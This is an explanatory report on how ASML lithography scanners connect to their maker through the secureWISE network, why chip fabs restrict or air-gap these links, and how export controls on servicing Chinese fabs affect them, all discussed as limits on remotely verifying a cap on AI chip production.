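# Air-gapped chip factories and lost scanner connections as a limit on remote verification

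## How a lithography scanner is connected to its maker

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns on a wafer, a light-sensitive disc of silicon. It projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The scanner shrinks the image of that pattern onto the wafer, one exposure after another. Chip factories, known as fabs, repeat this step for every layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Some fabs belong to companies that design their own chips, and others belong to foundries, which make chips designed by other firms.

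Scanners differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print most of the layers in chips. The most capable DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, and fabs use them only for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips, including the processors and memory that run AI.

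The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners. In DUV, it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, and about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. According to its *Customer Support* page, customers' fabs contain more than 5,000 of its lithography machines.

Because of these numbers, scanners come up in discussions of limits on AI. If governments agreed to cap the production of AI chips, a verifier, the body that checks compliance, would need to know what happens inside fabs, which are closed and guarded. Every advanced chip passes through a scanner many times, and one company makes the most important scanners. That company already receives telemetry, data that a machine sends automatically about its condition and operation, from many of them. A verifier with access to this telemetry might be able to check remotely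 whether a scanner is running. Proposals for such monitoring all depend on a network link that exists for maintenance and that the fab can close.

### The route from the scanner to ASML

ASML says a stopped scanner can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, and the person who understands a particular fault may be on another continent. Around 2000, the chip industry began looking for ways to deal with such faults remotely, which it called "e-diagnostics". International Sematech, a consortium of chipmakers, used the term to mean that a supplier's authorised staff could monitor, diagnose, configure and control a machine over a network from outside the factory. Burggraaf's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics*, a trade-press article from about 2001, describes ASML's first trial of one such product, between its demonstration lab in Tempe, Arizona, and its headquarters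 in Veldhoven.

ASML chose a different product, secureWISE. According to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a short biography of an ASML engineer from the trade association SEMI, the company began its search in 1999 and introduced the chosen system to customers in 2005 or 2006. ILS Technology, which later took the name Telit, originally sold secureWISE. In February 2025 PDF Solutions, which sells data software to chipmakers, announced that it had agreed to buy the business (PDF Solutions, 2025).

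Eduard Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, described the present arrangement in his talk *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* at PDF Solutions' users' conference in December 2025. Gerhardt (2025) states that secureWISE supports all ASML equipment, which means that any ASML machine can use it, though not every machine necessarily does. The diagram in the talk shows a network labelled serviceNET between the fab and ASML, with a stretch marked "last mile" on each side.

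Data travel from the scanner over the fab's internal network to the secureWISE server, a gateway inside the fab. According to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the server checks each user's identity, controls what the user may do, and keeps a timestamped log of what the user did. It also scans every file for viruses in both directions and quarantines anything suspicious. The fab's administrators decide through a single interface who may reach which machine. secureWISE's staff maintain the operating system and application software and update the virus definitions, typically daily.

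An encrypted tunnel carries data from the gateway across the last mile to serviceNET. This network belongs to secureWISE, not ASML. It is a private system of hubs, open only to subscribers, that connects fabs with equipment suppliers. Inside the tunnel, a second layer of encryption protects the traffic between its two endpoints. The data then crosses another last mile from serviceNET to ASML.

Gerhardt's diagram also contains the label SSEE, which PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* expands as Scheduler Server Enterprise Edition. This is software that fetches files from many fabs at once with nobody attending, either at fixed times or when a particular event occurs. An equipment maker can use it to collect log files every day from all its machines worldwide and to check each machine's status on a schedule. (A further label, CDL, stands on the diagram without an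 explanation.)

ASML's *Our business strategy* says the company's scanners produce a stream of real-time data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators. Gerhardt says the amount of machine data has tripled over the past ten years.

The fab's production-control computers exchange messages with each machine over a separate line from the supplier's, using an interface that predates remote diagnostics. Burggraaf quotes an equipment executive on the need for a "second wire" to carry the supplier's traffic. The fab can therefore still control its machines and keep wafers moving when the supplier is cut off. It does lose something, because it cannot read some of the data its machines record. *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, explains that the industry distinguishes "shareable" data, which the machine makes available to the factory through software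 interfaces, from "nonshareable" data, which the supplier keeps back, partly to protect its intellectual property. The supplier and customer agree on which data belongs in each category. A verifier that relied on the fab's copy of the data would get only the shareable part.

### What ASML can do over the link

Gerhardt lists four kinds of access:

- File downloads. ASML fetches files on demand or through scheduled jobs, some of which run centrally and some locally.
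- Web access. Engineers open pages on demand, and software uses the same route for automated performance monitoring.
- Remote viewing and control of the machine's screen, under the heading RTO. Abegglen (2025), in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, a talk at the same conference, spells this out as Real-Time Operations.
- Commands. Under the heading RAA, which the slides do not expand, ASML can "send authorized commands to equipment".

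The condition "upon operator approval" is attached only to controlling the screen, not to viewing it, downloads, web access or commands. Gerhardt does not specify who authorises the commands. Abegglen describes what is probably the same function, in which secureWISE runs "whitelisted" commands, meaning commands from a list that someone has approved beforehand.

Every request from ASML goes through the gateway, where the fab's administrators have already set the permissions. A person on the factory floor must approve each session of screen control. Everything else, including telemetry, runs on a standing permission that the fab can withdraw. Telemetry therefore continues during a night shift when nobody is free to approve a session.

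Abegglen also distinguishes automated bulk transfers from "episodic" connectivity, which an engineer opens to deal with a particular problem. A fab can permit episodic connections without permitting bulk transfers. At Intel, which is adopting secureWISE as its standard worldwide, Abegglen offers suppliers several levels of service, the lowest of which is a "Base Episodic Package". A machine on terms like these counts as connected, but its maker may receive nothing from it for weeks, until something breaks. These normal gaps would look like an outage to a verifier expecting telemetry, so the verifier would have to know which kind of connection a scanner had before treating missing data as unusual.

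### Four conditions of connection

Fabs range from letting nearly all data leave the site to letting none leave, and a single fab may treat two of its machines differently.

In an open connection, the supplier has its own line into the fab, with no third party in between. The line is usually a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted channel over shared lines. Abegglen's slides contrast a fab that has more than 100 of these supplier VPNs with one that has a single gateway. Over an open line, ASML could receive everything the scanner is able to send, in real time. The connection is still not fully open, because it has to cross the fab's firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving its network. Around 2001, the inspection-machine maker KLA-Tencor was installing its own remote-support system in customers' fabs. Burggraaf reports that the customers had complete control over which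 KLA-Tencor employees could use it, when, for how long and on which data.

A brokered connection passes through a gateway where the fab decides who may see or do what. SecureWISE, which is widely used, works this way. Abegglen counts more than 300 connected manufacturing sites and tens of thousands of machines, and PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* claims that the system connects nearly all production fabs that work with 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. These are a vendor's figures, and the data sheet's claim is about fabs, not individual machines. Administrators set permissions for each machine, so a fab could connect its etching equipment and leave its scanners off. ASML sees whatever the permissions allow, which may be full telemetry or a few hours of screen-sharing after a fault.

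In other fabs, no live link reaches the machine, but people still carry data out by hand. *Current Security Challenges in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Effective Countermeasures*, an article by the vendor Hagiwara Solutions, describes many chip production environments as air-gapped or reliant on standalone systems, with USB drives and maintenance computers as the remaining way in for malware. Abegglen lists USB drives and email attachments among the workarounds people use when a fab forbids remote access. Suppliers also bring computers and devices into fabs for repairs, patching and maintenance, and SEMI's E188 standard sets malware safeguards for this equipment.

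A log file on a USB drive can hold the same entries as one sent over the network, but ASML gets it later and only for the period the fab chose to hand over. Such a file is often good enough for finding a fault. It is much less useful to a verifier, because long periods may pass between files and the fab holds each file before anyone outside sees it.

An air gap is the complete separation of a machine or network from any outside network. Many air-gapped fabs presumably still hand over files, but the strictest let no machine data out at all, usually to protect their process secrets. ASML still learns a fair amount about the scanners in these strict fabs, mostly from people.

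ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees. Its first-line engineers work on site at the machines around the clock. ASML describes the work of Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer in Arizona, who begins the day with a report on the customer's problems over the past 12 hours and what the night team did about them. When a scanner is down, the first-line engineers work on it while Alameda studies its data remotely and, if the repair needs more time on the machine, asks the customer for it. Local staff resolve about 95% of issues. Most of this work could continue without a data link, though more slowly, and an engineer standing in front of a scanner can see whether it is running. Burggraaf's article already includes the complaint that when security rules keep data off the network, the supplier sends someone to the fab "to look at the same data".

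Specialists can also follow an engineer's work remotely without any connection to the scanner. ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* describes how, in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel, ASML specialists watched a service action at a customer's site through the on-site engineer's augmented-reality headset, which showed them what the engineer saw. This method works only if the fab allows a camera next to its machines.

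ASML also receives orders for spare parts. It fills more than 99% of them within 24 hours from stocks kept near customers' machines, so its records should show fairly precisely what a fab ordered and when. Steady orders for parts that wear out suggest that a scanner is in use, but they don't show how many wafers it has processed, and a fab with its own stock of spares could run for some time without ordering. ASML also sells upgrades, and when it helps a customer move a scanner, it learns where the scanner has gone. Owners can get release bulletins and spare parts lists from ASML's *CustomerNet* portal, but only after ASML has verified that they own its equipment.

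A verifier could use these channels to establish that a scanner exists, where it is and roughly whether it is in use, but not what it did on a particular night. The channels also depend on ASML being free to serve the fab, which export controls can prevent.

### Where the link can break

This connection has many parts that can fail, and the fab controls most of those on its own side. The table lists the parts of the brokered route in order, starting at the scanner. Its last column is an inference from the design that PDF Solutions and Gerhardt describe.

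| Where the break is | Who controls that point | What ASML would see |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner: off, under repair or crashed | The fab, and ASML's engineers during service | The gateway responds, the scanner does not |
| The fab's internal network, between scanner and gateway | The fab | The gateway responds, the scanner does not |
| Permissions on the gateway | The fab's administrators | The gateway responds and denies access |
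| The gateway itself | The fab (power, housing) and secureWISE (software) | No ASML machine behind that gateway responds |
| The fab's outer firewall | The fab | No ASML machine behind that gateway responds |
| The last mile on the fab's side | Probably a telecoms carrier, and the fab where the line enters its site | No ASML machine behind that gateway responds |
| A serviceNET hub | secureWISE | Several fabs stop responding together |
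| ASML's last mile, user accounts or scheduler | ASML | Many or all fabs stop responding together |

Breaks far from the scanner are easy to recognise. If machines at six unrelated chipmakers stop sending data in the same minute, the fault almost certainly lies with secureWISE or ASML. Breaks nearer the scanner are harder to tell apart, because ASML sees only that no answer arrives, whatever the cause.

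Suppose ASML's scheduler requests a scanner's log. If a digger has cut the cable outside the fab, the request stops at a serviceNET hub. If the fab's staff have closed the outer firewall, the request reaches the edge of the fab, where the firewall discards it. Firewalls commonly discard requests without replying, since a reply would reveal to an intruder that something is there. If the scanner is off, the request travels the whole route but gets no response. In all three cases, the scheduler waits until its time limit and records a failed transfer.

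ASML can narrow down the cause of a lost connection by checking whether the gateway responds. If it does, the connection works as far as the gateway inside the fab, but ASML still cannot tell whether the scanner is off, its network cable is unplugged or an internal firewall rule is blocking it. If the gateway does not respond, the cause may be a cut cable, a closed outer firewall or a site-wide power failure, and ASML cannot tell whether the scanners behind the gateway are printing wafers. ASML has told governments that it can detect when a machine loses its connection, which is believable given this design, but detecting the loss does not establish its cause.

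The number of machines affected is another clue to whether a cable was cut or a scanner was switched off, since a cut cable disconnects the whole fab and a switched-off scanner disconnects only itself. But a fab that wanted to hide one scanner's activity could make it look switched off with a firewall rule for that machine alone. The last data before the break also offer a clue. A scanner that shuts down in an orderly way may log the shutdown, whereas after a cable is cut the record stops abruptly, perhaps in the middle of a batch. The fab could fake an orderly shutdown too, by stopping the machine, disconnecting it and starting it again.

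If the link comes back, the scanner's stored logs are a better guide to whether it ran during the outage, since they should have entries for the missing hours only if it did. But old logs can disappear for ordinary reasons. For example, PDF Solutions advertises to fabs a function that automatically moves data off a machine and erases the originals, to keep a full disk from crashing the machine.

Even an explicit refusal from the gateway is hard to interpret. Design World's *Manage fab equipment remotely*, an older description of secureWISE, says the system can block certain users depending on a machine's state, so ASML might lose access because the scanner has entered a state in which the fab's rules always block outsiders. Maintenance can also break a link by accident. SEMI's *From static compliance to operational proof* advises fabs to recheck a machine's configuration after field service,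 software updates and local troubleshooting, all of which can change it. The gateway itself is also sometimes down. PDF Solutions gives its overall availability as 99.904%, which implies a little over eight hours of downtime a year.

How soon ASML notices a lost connection depends on how it collects the scanner's data. If logs are transferred once a day, a link that fails just after one transfer can stay down for almost 24 hours before the next is missed. Automated performance monitoring, which Gerhardt says lithography equipment needs around the clock, shortens the delay but cannot identify the cause. The quickest way to find the cause is for someone at ASML to call the engineer on duty at the fab, which works only where ASML still has an engineer there.

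## Why chipmakers isolate their machines, and how far they go

Chipmakers restrict the link between a scanner and ASML mainly because the scanner's data could reveal trade secrets and because any route into a fab could let in malware that stops production. Some governments also restrict what companies may send abroad, and some chipmakers may fear that an outsider could switch their machines off.

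### What a scanner's data could reveal

Telemetry exists for maintenance, but to work out why a scanner failed, an engineer usually needs to know what it was doing at the time. Telemetry records therefore describe the fab's production as well as the machine's health. Theft of a fab's designs and processes would give its competitors an advantage, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025), a draft security guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The examples below are inferences from how scanners work, not a description of ASML's log files.

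- Recipes. A recipe is the list of settings for one manufacturing step. For a scanner, it includes the amount of light in each exposure, the focus and the way each layer lines up with the one below. A rival struggling with the same step could copy the settings instead of finding them by experiment.
- Layer counts. Lynn and colleagues note that a modern chip may need more than 75 masks. A record of the masks that a fab's scanners load for one product would show how many layers it has and which of them need EUV.
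- Output. Suppose a product has 15 EUV layers, and the fab's EUV scanners record 30,000 wafer passes for it in a month. The fab is then making about 2,000 wafers of that product a month.
- Yields. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A scanner does not test chips, so it cannot measure the yield. But its logs could show how often the fab strips off a faulty layer and prints it again, and frequent reprinting suggests that the process is not yet under control.

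A foreign government could use these figures to estimate how many advanced chips another country makes. A verifier would want them for much the same purpose, since checking a cap on production requires some count of wafers. A fab has the most reason to withhold the records that would help a verifier most.

A foundry must protect its customers' secrets as well as its own. Customers send it their chip layouts as GDSII files, which *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) describes as highly proprietary. A scanner doesn't need these files, because the pattern is already on the mask, but its logs could still show how much each customer has ordered. If competing customers' chips pass through the same scanner, one log could expose all their order volumes. Customers already worry about what their manufacturer might learn. David Yoffie, a former Intel board member, argues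 in Fudzilla's *Intel's foundry problem is trust* (2025) that Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm hesitate to use Intel's foundry because Intel also competes with them.

Chipmakers also worry about leaks from the supplier at the other end of the link. ASML sells scanners to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so a leak at ASML could expose each company's secrets to the others. TSMC faced a suspected leak to another supplier in 2025. According to TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025), a former engineer took more than 700 photographs of documents about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. Some of the information allegedly reached employees of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies equipment to TSMC. Tokyo Electron also owns shares in Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that competes with TSMC at 2 nanometres.

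A Samsung employee also used a phone to copy confidential files in 2022. Samsung's work-from-home system blocks screen captures, so the employee displayed the files on a monitor and photographed them, as The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Caught Attempting to 'Leak' Core Semiconductor Technology* describes. These two cases are better evidence for banning phones than for cutting a scanner's connection, because neither leak passed through a chipmaking machine. Abegglen claimed in a sales talk that secureWISE had gone more than 20 years without a breach.

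### Networks, phones and service contracts

Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the chip-software company D2S, told LaPedus that many fabs and mask shops (the factories that make masks) air-gap their machines, physically separating them even from the office network. Many also ban phones and other devices that can communicate. Fujimura acknowledged that this is inconvenient when outside experts are trying to diagnose a fault, but said the industry considers it necessary.

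Many chipmakers also ban USB sticks inside the fab. If a fab applies that ban to suppliers too, they can't move log files by hand either, unless the fab offers another way to do it. Ryan Bond, a software engineer at Intel, told LaPedus that each company sets its own rules for equipment vendors, so ASML has to follow different rules at each customer.

Individual companies publish only fragments of these rules. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* mentions yearly meetings with suppliers on protecting proprietary information, and a vendor handbook on the subject that introduces a special vendor badge. Intel, which is moving its suppliers to secureWISE, relies on several layers of defence instead of complete separation. According to PDF Solutions' *Evolution of Cybersecurity For Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Wes Sparks, a director at Intel's foundry business, explained this choice in a talk by saying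 that Intel has old equipment that is hard to secure but also wants more people to be able to use the data from its machines.

Some fabs let suppliers watch their machines without letting data leave the site. Lynn and colleagues describe a room inside the factory where vendors have their own network for monitoring and adjusting certain settings. ASML's staff in such a room could see a scanner's data in real time while ASML's headquarters received none of it.

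A chipmaker can also reduce its need for outside help by doing more of the work itself. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which they do some of the routine maintenance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times in May 2024. These contracts give customers such as TSMC access to their own machines' systems. They also reduce the time ASML's engineers spend at the machine, which is one of the ways ASML learns about a scanner that sends no data.

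ASML also says in the same report that it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but the report doesn't define "proprietary". If the term covers recipes and wafer counts, ASML would see much less than the list above suggests, even over a fully working connection. Equipment makers already keep some of a machine's data from the fab, so each side would be withholding data from the other.

Refusing a connection costs the fab money. *eProbe Support secureWISE User Testimonial* (Schwarz, 2025) compares customers of the eProbe, an inspection machine made by PDF Solutions. Customers who allowed remote access needed at most a handful of software support visits in four years. A customer without it needed close to 20 in two years, each lasting one to two weeks, and its machines were down for longer. PDF Solutions has an interest in this comparison because it also sells secureWISE, and scanners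 may need different amounts of support. Still, the figures suggest that some chipmakers will pay a lot to keep a machine isolated. The supplier loses remote data but gets more time on site. If the 20 visits did not overlap, its engineers were there for between a fifth and two-fifths of those two years.

### Cameras during the pandemic

Before 2020, fabs were reluctant to let suppliers bring in cameras, which can record a competitor's equipment, screens and working methods. When travel stopped in March 2020, ASML needed fabs to allow cameras because its support headsets used them. GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, was the first customer to agree, according to Electronics360's *Using augmented reality to install and support semiconductor equipment* (2020). The two companies worked out how to use the cameras with the least risk to each other's secrets. By July, ASML had extended the system to more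 than 60 customers.

According to SEMI (2020), suppliers' use of software for remote diagnosis and management more than doubled between February and April 2020 and stayed at record levels in May and June. SEMI does not separate new permissions from heavier use of links that fabs had already approved, so either could explain the increase.

Rules against outside access can change within weeks, as they did during the pandemic, and some of those changes lasted. Schwarz began using secureWISE in 2021, when a customer wanted remote support during the pandemic, and was still using it in 2025. ASML told Electronics360 that it intended to keep the headsets as a core part of its service.

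Fabs had a strong reason to allow the headset camera. Without it, a broken scanner could have stood idle for weeks while its specialists were unable to travel. The access was also narrow, since an engineer inside the fab wore the headset and used it for a particular job. Even so, a manager at ASML said in May 2020 that it was "still very taboo to have a camera in the field", and Fujimura described phone bans as common practice that September. A permanent feed to a verifier would not help repair a broken scanner, so a fab would have less reason to accept it. It would have more reason if the same link also carried ASML's support, because closing the link would then slow repairs.

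### The 2018 virus at TSMC

Malware has stopped production at TSMC, the largest foundry. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to spread through its computers and machines in Taiwan from a new machine that TSMC was installing. Nobody had isolated the machine or checked it for viruses before connecting it to the company's network, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virus shuts down TSMC factories, impacting chip production*. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had spread around the world in 2017, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. At TSMC, it infected computers running Windows 7 without the latest security updates and made them restart repeatedly.

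Accounts differ on who made the mistake. SupplyChainBrain's *iPhone Chipmaker Blames WannaCry Variant for Plant Closures* (2018) reports that a supplier installed the tainted software without a virus scan. In its annual report for 2018, TSMC blames its own staff for an error during installation and says they did not know the equipment contained malware. It adds that its firewalls failed to stop the malware from spreading. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said no hacker had targeted the company.

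The virus reached plants in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, along Taiwan's west coast. TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected machines by 2 p.m. on 5 August (TSMC, 2018) and the rest by the next day. It first expected to lose about 3% of its revenue for the quarter, then lowered the estimate to no more than 2%. It reported a final loss of NT$2,596 million, or about US$85 million, in its accounts. TSMC said the virus had not compromised any confidential information.

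An air gap would not have prevented this. The malware arrived inside a machine that TSMC had bought, and it spread over the internal network, which a fab needs even if it has no link to the outside. A virus scan would probably have caught it, and better barriers between machines would have contained it. In response, TSMC introduced an automated system to prevent unprotected machines from being installed, and strengthened the firewalls and network controls that keep viruses from spreading between machines and between fabs.

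These barriers matter because chipmaking machines last longer than their software. LaPedus reports that a machine's operating system lasts four to six years on average, and quotes an equipment maker's estimate that the machines last three to four times as long. A single machine may contain eight computers, and a fab may have some 30 types of operating system. The fab often cannot update them when it wants to. Lynn and colleagues note that contracts and warranties can require it to coordinate with the supplier first, which delays security updates. The surrounding network therefore has to protect machines with known weaknesses, most simply by blocking all incoming connections.

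Attacks from outside have stopped fabs as well. In July 2020, ransomware halted production at X-Fab, a German foundry, for several days. Tower Semiconductor suffered a cyberattack that September and resumed operations four days later, according to LaPedus. A few days of lost production can cost a chipmaker more than years of slower repairs without a remote connection.

### What the security standards require

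The TSMC incident led to common industry standards. SEMI published two of them in early 2022, and both place most duties on equipment suppliers, including ASML.

TSMC and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a Taiwanese research body, led the work on SEMI E187, a security standard for new equipment. It sets minimum requirements for operating systems, network security, protection of the individual computers in a machine, and security monitoring. Chung's *Fortifying the Future* explains that suppliers have to build these features in before a machine leaves their factory. In 2023, the standard became a requirement in procurement contracts, apparently TSMC's own.

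The part of E187 most relevant to outside connections is network security. SEMI lists its requirements as including support for secure transmission protocols, which protect data in transit. A draft that LaPedus describes also called for suppliers to avoid high-risk network ports, such as port 445. A port is a numbered entry point through which a computer accepts a particular kind of traffic, and WannaCry spread through port 445.

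The SEMI E188 standard is meant to keep malware out of the factory during installation, repairs and updates. Intel and the software company Cimetrix led its development, and it covers both old and new equipment. Suppliers must scan machines for malware before shipping them, as well as the devices their engineers use for maintenance. They must also document each machine's network configuration so that it does not introduce insecure settings into the factory's network, according to SEMI.

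A later standard, E191, covers how a machine's computers report their security status. SEMI's first detailed specification under it, E191.1, uses SECS-II, a long-established format for messages between a machine and the factory's computers. These reports go to the fab, so a supplier or verifier would receive them only if the fab passed them on.

NIST's draft guide, published in February 2025, deals with remote access more directly. Staff from ASML, Intel, Tokyo Electron and other companies helped to write it. Lynn and colleagues recommend that a fab:

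- allow remote access only through approved and managed access points;
- show people standing at a machine when a remote connection to it is active;
- monitor traffic at the network's outer boundary and detect unauthorised remote connections;
- manage the accounts that vendors use for support, and limit outside users to what they need.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing* treats air-gapped systems as a normal part of a fab, and mentions them only because some controls, such as asking users for a second proof of identity, are difficult to apply there. The profile is voluntary, and in mid-2026 NIST's page still described it as under development.

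As these sources describe them, neither the SEMI standards nor the NIST guide requires a fab to cut its outside connections. A brokered connection like secureWISE fits them well, because the fab controls the single access point. A supplier's private line that the fab could not monitor would not fit, nor would a hidden monitoring device or a link to a verifier that the fab could neither see nor manage. A verifier could still ask for a connection that the fab must not close, but the agreement would have to state that obligation explicitly, because the industry's security rules assume that the fab is in control.

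### Laws on technology and data

The law can also discourage a fab from sharing data. Taiwan's national security law protects "national core technologies", and the arrests over TSMC's secrets led to the first trade-secrets case under that law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two former TSMC employees arrested*. An employee who sends process data to a foreign supplier without permission could face prosecution for harming national security as well as a lawsuit from the company.

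South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, has a similar category, "national core technology", in its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. A company that holds such technology must notify the government or obtain its approval before exporting it. These technologies include some processes for making advanced memory chips.

Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and the regulations that followed, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. The law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Detailed production records from SMIC, China's largest foundry, would be obvious candidates for "important data" if they covered advanced chips.

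How these laws apply to a scanner's telemetry depends on what the telemetry contains. A reading from a cooling pump is unlikely to count as protected technology, but a complete recipe might. A fab that is unsure can avoid the question by sending nothing. Governments that wanted scanner data for verification could not expect a fab to take the legal risk on its own, but they could remove this obstacle by writing an exception into the agreement and their own laws.

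### How many scanners have a connection

The share of ASML's scanners that have a remote connection is not public. The closest the company has come to giving one is Gerhardt's statement that secureWISE supports all its equipment, but customers decide whether to use it, and the practices above show that some refuse.

The coverage figures for secureWISE are high, but they count fabs, not machines. In February 2025, PDF Solutions said that more than 100 equipment vendors used it to reach machines in over 190 fabs. The company's data sheet claims coverage of nearly all 300-millimetre fabs, whereas PDF Solutions (2025) says only that its network would include most of them. Quartr's *PDF Solutions (PDFS) M&A Announcement summary* (2025) puts the share at over 90%, but it is an automated summary of company material and could contain errors. The newer count of more than 300 sites includes companies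 that package and test chips, so more fabs have not necessarily joined.

Even in connected fabs, many machines seem to have no connection of their own through secureWISE. Wei said in 2018 that TSMC alone had installed tens of thousands of machines, and Abegglen gives the same rough figure for all of secureWISE's sites and suppliers together. Both figures are vague, and some of TSMC's machines have presumably gone out of use since 2018.

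The figure "tens of thousands" leaves the share of machines with a connection unclear. TSMC has estimated that a large chipmaker might have 1,500 machines. If the 300 sites averaged 500 machines each, they would have 150,000 in total. "Tens of thousands" could mean anything from 20,000 to 99,000, so roughly 13% to 66% of the machines would have a connection.

The share of scanners that are connected could be well above the average. Scanners are among the most expensive machines in a fab, and an idle one is costly. Abegglen lists among the industry's old attitudes the belief that remote access is "only for a few privileged OEMs" (equipment makers), and ASML would probably be one of them. Some scanners may also use a direct line that secureWISE's figures leave out. But a scanner's records are unusually revealing, so a secretive fab has more reason to isolate a scanner than, say, a cleaning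 machine.

The connected scanners are also unlikely to be a random sample. Fabs that print the most advanced chips have the most to lose from a leak, and those fabs would matter most to an agreement on AI chips. Even if 90% of scanners sent telemetry, the missing 10% could include many of those a verifier most wanted to see.

ASML could answer the question itself. Its scheduler needs a list of the machines it collects files from, and the company knows roughly how many machines it has sold and where they are. It could compare the two to work out what share of machines is on the list, by model and by country, without revealing any customer's production data.

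## How limits on servicing Chinese fabs changed the connection

Export controls can end a connection that both the fab and ASML want to keep. The rules that apply to China so far restrict servicing but don't order anyone to disconnect a scanner. Servicing broadly means maintenance, repair, parts, software updates and technical support for an installed machine, though each law defines it differently. How a rule affects the connection depends on whether it covers remote support, software sent to the machine, and data the machine sends out.

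### American engineers leave in October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department published rules meant to keep China from making advanced chips. They required any "US person" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if that only meant servicing a machine with no American content. A US person was a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law or anyone inside the United States. A fab counted as advanced if it made, for example, logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more.

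The rule applied to remote work as well, so an American engineer in Arizona who diagnosed a fault in a Chinese fab over the network needed the same licence as one standing beside the machine. Sending software to the fab also required a licence, because the rule covered transmitting items as well as shipping them. It had no provision on data sent out of the fab.

YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, lost much of its American support within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, had paused support for equipment already installed there and were withdrawing staff. ASML told its US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until further notice. That instruction went further than the rule, which applied only to fabs making advanced chips. A company unsure where a new rule ends may stop more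 than the rule requires, including data links, which are easy to shut off.

ASML's scanners were less affected than the American machines, because engineers who were not US persons could keep servicing them. ASML said that month that it expected only a limited direct effect on its 2023 shipments. A year later, the US exempted Americans who work for companies based in the US or in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands.

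The 2022 press reports describe people leaving and support pausing, but they don't describe network links closing. Remote support by Americans presumably stopped too, because the rule covered it. American machines at YMTC could have kept sending logs after the engineers left, but the reports don't show whether any did.

### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, on 1 September 2023. A year later, it added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Until then, the US had claimed the power to license exports of those two models.

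These rules cover exports of goods, software and technical knowledge, including listed scanners and the components and software specially designed for them. Under EU law, sending software electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, so ASML needs a licence to send specially designed software over the link to a listed scanner in Shanghai, just as it does to ship a specially designed part. Remote advice is less clear-cut. ASML needs a licence if the advice transfers controlled technology, but telling the fab to restart a computer probably transfers none. Telemetry travels into the Netherlands, so receiving it is not a Dutch export.

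The Dutch government can therefore restrict servicing without banning it, by refusing licences for parts and updates. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of that year. No general halt followed, and in June 2026 Bloomberg still described the Netherlands as resisting a servicing ban. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) lists an end to servicing machines already sold to Chinese customers among the effects of a proposed American law, which suggests that ASML had not already stopped. The Dutch government may still have refused licences for particular fabs without announcing it.

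Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its own licensing list in July 2023, which matters for scanners because Nikon makes immersion machines. Japanese law requires licenses for exports of goods and transfers of technology, so it covers parts, software and some remote advice in much the same way, and it does not restrict incoming data.

### The US rule of December 2024

In December 2024, the US extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, using the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. The extension could in principle have covered ASML's scanners, but the US exempted equipment exported from a list of countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so scanners shipped from Veldhoven stayed under Dutch licensing.

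The rule also confirmed that software keys, the codes that unlock a machine's functions or renew permission to use them, fall under the same controls as whatever they unlock. So a supplier subject to the rule could not avoid the licence requirement by leaving the software on the machine and sending only the key. Like the 2022 rule, this one did not address data leaving China.

### What the MATCH Act counts as servicing

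The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would go much further. Members introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Under both versions, US officials would first ask allied countries that make key equipment to match US controls. If an ally did not do so within 150 days, the US would impose its own controls on that ally's equipment and the servicing of that equipment.

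The legal claim again rests on American technology, and under the bill any American content above zero percent is enough. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that kept servicing machines in violation of the controls could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology.

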